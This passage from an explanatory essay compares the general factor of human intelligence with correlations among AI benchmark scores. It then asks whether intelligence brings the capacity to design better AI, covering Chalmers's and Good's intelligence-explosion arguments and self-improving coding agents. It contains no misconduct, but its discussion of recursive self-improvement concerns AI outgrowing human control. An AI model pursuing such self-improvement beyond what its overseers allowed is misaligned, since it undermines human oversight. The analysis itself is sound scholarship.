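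Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and drew every limit independently. Without any help between abilities, the final levels didn't correlate. When they set every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The algebra shows why. Solving the equation for these values gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

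The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, which is enough to make any two of them correlate at 0.51. Two people could have the same high average, one because an exceptional memory helped everything else and the other because of an exceptional gift for language.

If mutualism is right, g should become stronger during childhood, as abilities have more time to affect each other. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor became slightly stronger up to about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from age groups taking different numbers of tests. The study therefore did not confirm mutualism, though it acknowledged important limitations.

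Kovacs and Conway's account, process overlap theory, resembles Thomson's but drops the random sampling. In their view, most tests require the same executive processes, which researchers have identified mainly by studying working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Each test also requires processes specific to its content. A vocabulary test and a mental rotation test correlate because both use executive processes, and two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly because they share verbal processes as well. The theory fits the hierarchy of abilities and explains how brain damage can impair spatial ability while leaving verbal ability intact. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index that summarises specific abilities without causing them, much as a price index summarises prices.

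Correlations alone can't show which account is right, because van der Maas and colleagues show that some versions of mutualism imply exactly the same correlations as a common cause. The evidence from brain damage counts against a single general ability that people use for every task. It is weaker evidence against a property such as neural speed, which could affect many separate abilities.

### Is g a statistical myth?

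In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) rejects the usual case for g, arguing that researchers have mistaken a way of summarising correlations for evidence of what caused them. He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. He also analysed data on cars and found a leading factor that rose with price, weight and engine size. This factor describes how big a car is, but nobody thinks it causes the car to be heavy.

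Shalizi then built a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to all 11 tests. He gave the tests to 1,000 simulated people, and one factor described 48% of the variance. The data also passed a standard check for whether a single factor was enough to explain the correlations. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, one factor described 29% of the variance on average, which is still within the range he reports for real intelligence tests. He admits the model is too simple, because real tests fail the single-factor check that his simulated tests passed.

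He also suspects that the positive manifold partly results from how psychologists choose tests. If they accept a new intelligence test only when it correlates with the old ones, the accepted tests will necessarily correlate positively with each other.

Defenders of g reply that it predicts more than test performance. Krakauer describes it as a strong predictor of educational attainment, job performance and health. Ian Deary writes in The Psychologist that about half the variance in test intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80. Shalizi accepts for the sake of argument that IQ can predict grades and salaries, but says this doesn't require a single cause. He guesses that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would predict success even better, though nobody would think it measured a single trait.

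Another reply is that g hardly depends on which tests one uses. Johnson and colleagues gave three separately developed batteries, with a total of 42 tests, to 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their family members. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another visual patterns, and the third was more balanced. The g factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the study with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for those with a battery of four similar reasoning tasks, where the lowest was 0.77.

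This shows that g is not an artefact of one test battery, which counts in its favour. But Thomson's model leads to the same result. If each test uses a random 30% of the mind's elements, ten tests together use about 97% of them, so two batteries with no test in common still measure nearly the same total. Shalizi is therefore right that a strong general factor is not evidence of a single cause, though he allows that one may exist. His critics are also right that g is a stable and useful measure.

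### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected a single general intelligence in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind* and proposed seven separate ones: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Brain damage that impairs spatial ability but not language, or the reverse, supports the idea that the mind has distinct parts, as do developmental disorders with similarly uneven effects.

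But distinct abilities can still correlate. Scores on linguistic, mathematical and spatial tests correlate in ordinary test batteries, and musical talent correlated with every school subject in Spearman's table. Van der Maas and colleagues note that their model would produce independent intelligences like Gardner's if abilities helped each other only within separate groups, and that g would then disappear. Since g does appear in real data, Gardner's list is more plausible as a list of different abilities than of independent ones. The case is less clear for skills that standard tests barely measure, such as understanding other people.

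### Other species

Researchers look for g in animals using tasks such as solving problems, responding to new objects and unlearning a habit. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice, as well as a 2017 review, *The evolution of general intelligence*. In it, Judith Burkart and colleagues found recent studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence. They also warned that a statistical factor needs further checks before anyone interprets it as a general ability, particularly in primates.

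A positive manifold therefore doesn't depend on language or schooling. But each study compares members of one species, so it doesn't place mice and people on the same scale, and their general factors may have different causes. The same caution applies to the general factors researchers have found among AI models.

A factor also leaves out whatever all the members of a group have in common. Nearly everyone learns to speak, so the ability to learn a language at all contributes almost nothing to g in humans, although it is one of the largest differences between humans and mice. This is a problem for using g to define Chalmers's AI++, which is as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse, because we can't measure that distance from differences among people. IQ scores don't help either, because they only show where someone stands relative to other people, with the average set at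 100.

### Differences between people and changes within one

Kovacs and Conway imagine a man called John who does well on both vocabulary and mental rotation. From the correlation between the tests, we can infer that someone who is good at one is probably good at the other, but not that John used the same ability for both. They also point out that the last survivor of a meteor strike could still think but would not have g, because g describes differences between people.

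A pattern across people can reverse within one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists, because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes. So a strong general factor is not enough to show that someone who improves at one task will improve at others.

The rival explanations of g imply different effects from such improvement. If a single property such as neural speed affects every ability, raising it improves performance on every test. If Thomson is right and each test uses 30% of the mind's elements, strengthening one element improves performance on only about three tests in ten. In the mutualism simulation, raising one ability's limit by 1 point raises that ability's final level by 1.14 points and the final level of each of the other 15 abilities by 0.19. All three explanations are compatible with the same correlations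 between people.

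## Whether AI models have a general factor

Researchers have repeated Spearman's study with AI models in place of schoolchildren. The tests are benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

AI models' scores on different benchmarks are nearly always positively correlated, and the general factor usually accounts for more of the variance than g does in people's test scores. But the models in one sample can vary far more than the pupils of one school. They can differ in size, cost and age, and any of these differences could make scores on all the benchmarks rise or fall together.

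### The first studies

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the first large study in 2024. Kearns (2026) describes their method in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They expected the 12 tests to separate into abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but they could not fit a statistical model with that structure. The model that fit had a general factor that contributed to every test and a smaller factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

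The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to speak of achievement rather than intelligence, because the factor resembled crystallised knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

Other researchers found more factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, in a sample of 29 models. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) cites a later study that found eight in 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog* on AI evaluation attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests too narrow to cover all the relevant abilities.

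The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. The study that found eight factors kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same shape would produce.

These results differ in their number of factors, but they conflict less than they seem to. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a general factor could sit above all three, as g sits above the broad abilities in Carroll's hierarchy.

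### Newer models and more tests

Later samples contain stronger models and a wider range of tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76.

Krakauer found an even more dominant factor in a much smaller sample. The study covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. Those five benchmarks test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

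Models' scores correlate even between benchmarks on very different subjects. *Benchmark correlations*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between two in different categories. A model's score on a mathematics test therefore predicts its coding score almost as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics test.

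Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, studied many more models and benchmarks (84 and 133), although public results fill only 23% of the table of scores. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest. Their predictions were most accurate when they used two numbers to describe each model, and adding a third made the predictions less accurate. One number tracks overall strength. The other separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from models that are relatively better at competition mathematics and searching the web. The researchers could predict a model's other published scores from its results on five benchmarks, with a median error of about 4 points out of 100.

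In the parts of the table with no gaps, the first component accounted for 78 to 90% of the variance. But those parts are small. Only six models had scores on the same 13 benchmarks, and six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so a large first component is less surprising than it sounds.

Models that do well at one kind of creative task tend to do well at others, even though a person who writes good poems need not be an inventive engineer. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave 83 models 67 sets of creative tasks in six areas, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in the six area averages. Averaging many tests strengthens the correlations by cancelling out some of the tests' individual noise. But Beaty and colleagues also compared people and models on the same five tasks, and creativity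 was significantly more general in the models, though the best person still beat the best model.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) seems to contradict all this, because it puts the effective number of dimensions in a set of benchmarks at 4.8, or 4.3 after merging closely related models. This number is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1 if one component has all the variance, and it equals the number of tests if they don't correlate.

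The ten tests from the previous section, which all correlate with each other at 0.3, have one eigenvalue of 3.7 and nine of 0.7. Their effective number of dimensions is 100/18.1, or about 5.5, even though their first component is more than five times as large as any other. An effective number between 4 and 5 is therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

### Why models could correlate without a shared ability

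The most obvious alternative explanation is scale. Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more training compute (the calculation used in training) do better on most tests. Newer models usually have more of both, as well as better training methods. A sample that includes models from 2019 and 2025 will show strong correlations between test scores because the newer models score higher on most tests.

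Spearman's product rule shows how strongly two tests can correlate just because newer models score higher on both. If release date correlates at 0.7 with the scores on each test, and nothing else connects the tests, their scores will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

This correlation would be real, but like the size factor Shalizi found in cars, it would not show that one ability produces both scores.

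Shared training data could have a similar effect. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. Training on more of this text exposes a model to more history, code and mathematics, so its scores in all three can rise even if it learns each subject separately. This is close to Thomson's account of g, with facts and procedures as the independent elements.

Developers also train for the same tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, and developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, the general factor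 would mainly measure how much money and effort a company had spent.

A general factor can appear to weaken when benchmarks become too easy and saturate, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A few points of luck hardly change the order of models whose scores range from 20% to 90%, but they largely decide the order when all the models score between 93% and 95%. The benchmark then stops correlating with others.

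### What remains after controls

Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Haznitrama and colleagues removed the effects of size or date before extracting their factors. Four other studies removed at least one possible cause of the correlations.

| Study | Sample | Removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tests | Model size | Average correlation of 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Release date | First component with 90% of the variance | 77% |
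| Zhu | 96 model versions, 12 tests | Release date | First factor with 74.5% of the shared variance | 59.6% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 models, 6 creative areas | Fluid reasoning | Internal consistency of 0.96 | 0.91 |

Kearns tested openly available models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on reasoning tasks ranging from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as they change places. By the previous section's formula for equal correlations, the first component explains about 66% of the variance when the average correlation among 19 tests is 0.64, and about 51% when it is 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the general factor in this sample, but a large factor remains after controlling for size.

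Kearns goes further and considers the general factor largely a stand-in for model size. A standard analysis of the scores gave one factor with 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained about 47% of the differences on that factor. Kearns prefers an analysis that gave three main factors, at 41%, 36% and 14%. It included model size and also allowed for the S-shaped curve that scores follow, which is flat near the level of guessing and near 100%. But when Kearns allowed for the curve and left size out, the three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because the analysis allowed for the curve, with size contributing very little.

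In Krakauer's sample, release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. If two benchmarks were related only through release date, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with date, which here would fall between 0.47 and 0.72. A first component that explains 90% of the variance on five tests implies an average correlation of nearly 0.88, so date explains much of the pattern but not all. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average.

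A model that is better at one task than others released around the same time tends to be better at other tasks too. Differences in size could still explain this, since companies often release large and small models at the same time.

Zhu's data are the most recent. They come from a leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and include four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Parallel analysis found one factor both before and after the adjustment for date. The estimated drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Some of the 96 entries are the same model with different settings, and when Zhu kept only one entry per model, the drop grew to 24 points.

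Among the 58 models for which Zhu also had compute figures, adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu explains that newer models are also larger, so the two measures overlap. It is still odd that the fuller adjustment had the smaller effect, which suggests that samples of this size cannot measure the drop precisely.

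Beaty and colleagues asked whether creativity is distinct from reasoning. They tested fluid reasoning with puzzles about strings of letters in unfamiliar alphabets, which a model can't solve by recalling examples. Scores on these puzzles correlated at 0.55 with creativity. After the researchers controlled for reasoning, the six creative areas still formed one factor. The table gives internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between the areas. The reported fall in alpha corresponds to a drop in that average from about 0.8 to about 0.63.

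So fluid reasoning, as these puzzles measure it, doesn't account for the creativity factor. Model size is a more plausible explanation, because among the 42 models with known sizes, creativity correlated at 0.69 with total parameters. The correlation was only 0.37 with active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given piece of text. None of the reported checks on the factor controlled for size.

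Controlling for date or size can also remove real differences in ability. Zhu points out that newer models really are better, so part of the trend over time is progress. These controls test only whether models of similar age or size still differ in general ability, and the evidence suggests that they do.

None of the four studies controlled for shared training data or for training aimed at the same tests. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a very unusual benchmark also follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for the models.

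### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the next six months. The share fell to 64% among models released from September 2024, when companies began to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that models used to improve in step because every company was building larger versions of the same design, and that they have since begun to specialise.

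The last figure comes from only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways however many tests they take. Krakauer accepts that no significance test is possible, so the fall to 64% is only suggestive.

A comparison on five benchmarks offers slightly stronger evidence. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two earlier periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in design, since models released within a few months of each other show almost no trend over time. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%, so some of the tests were getting close to their maximum, which could explain part of the fall.

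Zhu's newer sample also counts against a collapse. It dates from almost two years after the first reasoning models, and its first component still accounts for 79% of the variance on 12 benchmarks. This figure isn't directly comparable with Krakauer's, because Zhu's models span a longer period and were tested on different benchmarks.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation beyond the general factor by subtracting the first component from every score and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as some skills improving at the expense of others.

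The subtraction itself produces most of these negative signs. All five tests contribute almost equally to the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its general level on some tests must therefore be below that level on others. With five tests, this makes the average correlation about −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24.

The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These look like two groups of related skills, which Krakauer calls reasoning and execution. There is no sign that improving at one makes a model worse at the other. When Krakauer removed only the trend over time, even school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at 0.47.

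### How much one number captures

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because hard and easy benchmarks share one scale, the index can compare two models that never took the same test.

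The index fits the data well, but its units are a convention. The scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to a version of GPT-5. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. A single index can therefore rank models without measuring how much more capable one is than another.

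Zhu measured how much is lost by summarizing a model's performance in a single number, by predicting each of the four professional benchmarks from the other 11 tests. A plain average of those tests explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically reliable with the prediction methods that fitted the data best, but three factors did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore provides most of the information needed for a rough comparison of models.

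Some of the variation that the general component does not explain reflects the choices of particular companies. Epoch AI also found a weaker component. Models that score high on it do relatively well at operating a computer and at tasks with many steps, and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It is only borderline significant, but Anthropic had concentrated on programming tasks of this kind, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

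*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimated separate abilities for many subjects and found that most were close to the general factor, while a smaller group differed from it substantially. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from six older benchmarks and found three factors, including one that reflected multi-step arithmetic and one that reflected whether models resist common misconceptions. Even within a single factor, the uncertainty was too large to rank the leading models decisively.

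A single index is therefore most useful for comparing models from different generations, and much less useful for comparing close rivals. It works worst when the scale also includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) added human results to Epoch's data. Most people score almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles that many models do badly on. On four-option graduate-level science questions, skilled non-specialists got 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model got about 95%. A single index cannot represent both results, because it gives people only one position relative to each model.

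The Policy Lab used four axes instead: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work on long tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version was much better than a single axis at predicting scores that had not been used to fit it. At the end of August 2026, it put the best models ahead of every human group on the science axis but behind human experts on fluid intelligence.

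The exact number of axes is less certain, because only 6% of the table is filled with scores. The Policy Lab arrived at these four only after building assumptions into the analysis, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar reversal with Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid reasoning that involves completing patterns. People got about 81% right when the patterns were pictures and 43% when they were strings of symbols, while the models did better with symbols than with pictures. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, but this result is based on at most ten models.

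AI models can have a strong general factor and still have weaknesses like this. If every model fails at an important task, that failure doesn't affect the factor, just as the ability to learn a language contributes almost nothing to g in people.

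## Being smart without being able to build smart machines

Every model might fail at designing better AI. A model could score very well on all the benchmarks in the last section and still be unable to build a better model, and we couldn't tell this from the general factor.

Suppose we measure intelligence as the average of ten capacities, each scored from 0 to 100. One of the ten is design capacity, the ability to create or improve intelligent systems. A person scores 50 on everything. A machine scores 90 on nine capacities and 0 on design. The machine's average is 81, so by this measure it is far more intelligent than the person, but only the person can improve a machine. In a weighted average, the person would score higher only if design had more than 4/9 (about 44%) of the total weight.

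So being more intelligent does not entail being better at building intelligent machines. If nobody averaged more than 50, this machine would meet Chalmers's definition of AI+, which doesn't require skill at design. People could keep building better machines, but his sequence, in which each AI builds the next, would stop at AI₁.

A less extreme machine would also stop the sequence. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to improve itself without limit. If an AI could make only systems as intelligent as itself, we would get many of them but no intelligence explosion.

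### Good's definition and what it costs

Good avoids this problem by counting machine design among the activities at which an ultraintelligent machine must surpass everyone, so a machine that can't design machines doesn't qualify.

The drawback is that his starting point already includes a superhuman designer of machines. Success at chess, law exams or mathematical proofs doesn't establish that anyone will build one. A machine could outperform people at everything else on the list without showing that it can outperform them at designing machines, which is the most important item.

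The definition also leaves out the order in which machines acquire their abilities. If the ability to design machines comes last, machines could be better than us at everything else for decades without an explosion. If it comes early, an explosion could begin while machines are still worse than us at most things. A much narrower machine would then have started the explosion, and Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a result of it.

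### Geniuses, game players and evolution

Many brilliant people can't make a mind more intelligent. In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang observes that plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and a few have one of 160, but none of them has managed to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which sounds easier than creating a superhuman mind. They can't make animals more intelligent either. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel quotes the passage in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. An economist writing for Econlib similarly observes that smarter creatures show no clear tendency to increase their own intelligence.

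Hoel doubts that superintelligence is possible but doesn't accept Chiang's argument. One problem with the argument is that people's failure to raise their own intelligence may have more to do with how hard brains are to modify than with how capable people are. Nobody can rewrite part of a brain, test the result and undo the change. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, notes that we have access to our own source code, our DNA, but don't understand how it produces our intelligence. People have done far better with software, which is much easier to copy and edit. Programmers who could not raise anyone's IQ by 30 points turned weak Go programs into ones that beat every human player.

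One of those programs, AlphaGo Zero, is a skilled player that cannot build smart machines. Google DeepMind announced it in 2017, and it reached a superhuman level in three days by playing against itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that people designed the learning algorithms in work of this kind, and that the algorithms stayed fixed. AlphaGo Zero could therefore improve its play but not the way it learned. Engineers could train a system in the same way on a hundred other activities, but unless designing learning algorithms was one of them, there would be no guarantee that the system would learn to do it.

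Evolution, by contrast, built us even though it would score 0 on planning, language and nearly everything else we might test. So intelligence is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for building minds. But evolution took billions of years, and an intelligence explosion needs builders that work much faster.

### Walsh's "meta-intelligence" argument

Walsh, a computer scientist, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that they would then race ahead by improving themselves. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that this idea confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it.

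An AI system may use machine learning to get better at understanding texts or proving mathematical identities, but Walsh sees no reason why it should also be able to improve the learning algorithm. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had transformed speech and image recognition by 2016, largely through bigger networks and more data. But getting better at recognising speech had not made any system better at deep learning. Human researchers had made each improvement to the algorithms through hard work. Learning algorithms also tend to reach a limit on a given task that no adjustment gets them past.

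Walsh finds the same pattern in people. We can get better at a particular task much more easily than we can get better at learning in general. Average scores on IQ tests have risen over the past century, but slowly, and raising your own score is about as hard as it ever was.

Walsh directs the argument at Chalmers, who wrote that once we produce AI by machine learning, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". This is an odd target, because the sentence is about what humans could do after building the first AI. It supports the extension premise, which gets from AI to AI+ and doesn't require a machine to improve itself. Walsh's objection applies better to the amplification premise, where AI₁ has to build AI₂. Against that premise, it amounts to denying the proportionality thesis, the claim that design capacity rises in proportion to intelligence.

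Walsh's examples also make the gap look wider than it has to be. Recognising speech has almost nothing in common with designing an algorithm, but programming and mathematics are a large part of that work. He was right that the deep learning systems of 2016 had not improved themselves, but ten years later, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only broad supervision.

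Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence is by definition better than people in every domain, including AI research, so it could improve its successors up to any physical limits. He concedes that nobody knows whether such improvement is possible, and calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's six.

The reply has the same weakness as Good's definition. It describes what a superintelligence could do once it existed, while Walsh was asking how machines would get that far.

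### Do individuals build minds, or do civilisations?

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argues in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018) that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. He points out that none of the billions of people who have lived has done so. If superhuman AI comes, he writes, civilisation as a whole will have created it, with its books, computers, mathematics and accumulated knowledge. He concludes that a superhuman AI will be no better able than a single person to design something greater than itself.

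The failure of billions of people to build a smart machine is weak evidence. Before 1903, billions had also failed to build a working aeroplane, but most never tried, and those who did lacked engines and materials that came later. The argument's more interesting claim is that the ability to design AI belongs to groups rather than individuals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) answers Chollet's essay almost line by line. Yudkowsky says Chollet's argument needs something like the premise that if civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. He argues that chess and Go refute this premise. Human players built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days. On this argument, anyone who thinks building AI is different has to explain why.

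Yudkowsky also argues that people combine their abilities badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, guided by four strong players. Combined, his opponents had thousands of times as much brain tissue as he did. People exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing. An AI could have a larger and faster "brain", connect directly to its own tools, and specialise in programming, which humans did not evolve to do.

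These examples are about playing games, which is a different activity from building a game player. AlphaGo Zero outdid civilisation at Go, but a research team from that civilisation built it, using a great deal of computing power. Chess may also suit individuals unusually well, since a game is one line of decisions that a single mind can follow. AI research needs many experiments at once, as well as chips and data that other people produce. Yudkowsky allows for some of this, guessing that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50 times.

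Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI need not have the limits of one human brain. But he exposes a gap in the arguments of Good and Chalmers, who both use the cleverest individual as their standard. If a company with 2,000 researchers builds a machine slightly better at design than any one of them, the machine meets that standard but is by itself far worse at building AI than the company. Chalmers's induction requires AI₁ to surpass its creator, which here is the whole company.

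Hall thinks the scientific community can improve its own understanding without limit, even if no individual scientist can, because new generations aren't held to the fixed ideas of earlier ones. If we can build one machine with human-level intelligence, he argues, we can build a community of them that could improve itself in the same way. On this view, an intelligence explosion would require a great many machines as capable as research scientists, so he expects it to start more slowly than others do.

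The delay may be short, because Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run millions of such researchers. But copying a machine only multiplies the abilities it already has, so a million copies of the machine that scored 0 on design would make no more progress than one. Hall remarks that chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, and more chimpanzees would not help.

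### What the counterexample proves

People who cite someone who is smart but can't build smart machines may have any of three claims in mind: that intelligence can occur without design capacity, that it usually does, or that it will in the systems companies build. The example proves the first claim, because one exception is enough to refute the idea that greater intelligence always brings greater design capacity. It provides no evidence about how common such exceptions are.

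Even a very strong correlation allows exceptions. Suppose that general ability and design capacity both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8. Among systems two standard deviations above average in general ability, or better than about 98% of systems, roughly one in 260 would still be below average at design. Finding one such exception would tell us very little about the other systems at that level.

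Whether general intelligence and the ability to build smart machines usually go together depends on what we compare. Across species they seem to, because the only animal that has built AI is also the one that does best at most other intellectual tasks. Most people with high IQs could not design a learning algorithm, but neither could most people with average IQs, so this doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated. Chalmers argues that small differences between people can matter enormously. Alan Turing's designs led to the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But that compares people who differ in design capacity, and doesn't show how much of the difference came from general intelligence.

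Studies of AI systems have found that more capable models are not always better at tasks involved in building AI. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had twenty models write answers to instructions, then trained five smaller models on those answers. Answers from the larger and stronger models did not necessarily produce better results, partly because they didn't always suit the model being trained. Writing training examples is only a small part of building AI.

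Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing a system that is smart but can't build smart machines. They worked with agents, programs built around a language model, that improve by rewriting their own code. In some runs, people had written the procedure for deciding what to change, while in others the agents could rewrite that procedure too. Both kinds of run produced agents that were much better at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The differences between the two kinds of run were not statistically significant.

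The researchers then gave agents from both kinds of run 50 attempts to improve a different program, which graded solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Agents from runs with the fixed procedure improved it little or not at all, while agents from runs that could rewrite the procedure improved it greatly. So agents with similar skill at the original tasks differed widely in their skill at improving programs. The experiment was small, with five runs of each method. The language model inside the agents never changed, so the experiment measured the ability to write better software around a model, which is easier than making a better model.

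### Aiming at design capacity directly

An intelligence explosion could still happen if developers can build design capacity on purpose. They can train a system to design AI, test whether it succeeds, and keep the versions that do, rather than make it generally intelligent and hope that it turns out to be a good designer. An explosion needs only one line of systems that are good at designing AI, even if many other intelligent systems are not. Chalmers allows for this by noting that his proportionality thesis could hold for just one class of AI systems. He adds that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself.

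Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Such proofs are too difficult in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with experiments. An agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks and stores working versions as starting points for further changes. Zhang and colleagues report that its score on a full programming benchmark rose from 14% to 31% over 80 rounds.

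This works because editing one's own code is programming, so a better programmer is likely to be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues contrast programming with poetry, where writing better poems would not necessarily help an agent edit its code. But *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers found that even in programming, an agent's test score can be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. Developers who know about this gap can select for self-improvement, as these designers do when they judge an agent by how well its descendants perform.

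Programming has become one of the things AI does best, and AI companies have a reason to keep improving it, since it speeds up their own work. In 2007, Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because so little progress had been made in getting computers to write programs.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) had already argued on theoretical grounds that the only domains necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion are those that concern increasing intelligence. This was a reply to Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest. On Benthall's account, a machine could set off an explosion even if it were bad at poetry and everything else that doesn't help it build a better machine.

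That shortens the list of abilities, but the list may still be long. Hall cites a colleague who said automatic programming had stalled because a program can't understand a brief description of what someone wants without arbitrary knowledge of the real world. Building AI could likewise require most of what we call general intelligence. And "sufficient" is true only of an explosion in the ability to build. If nothing else improved with it, the resulting machines would be superb only at building more machines like themselves.

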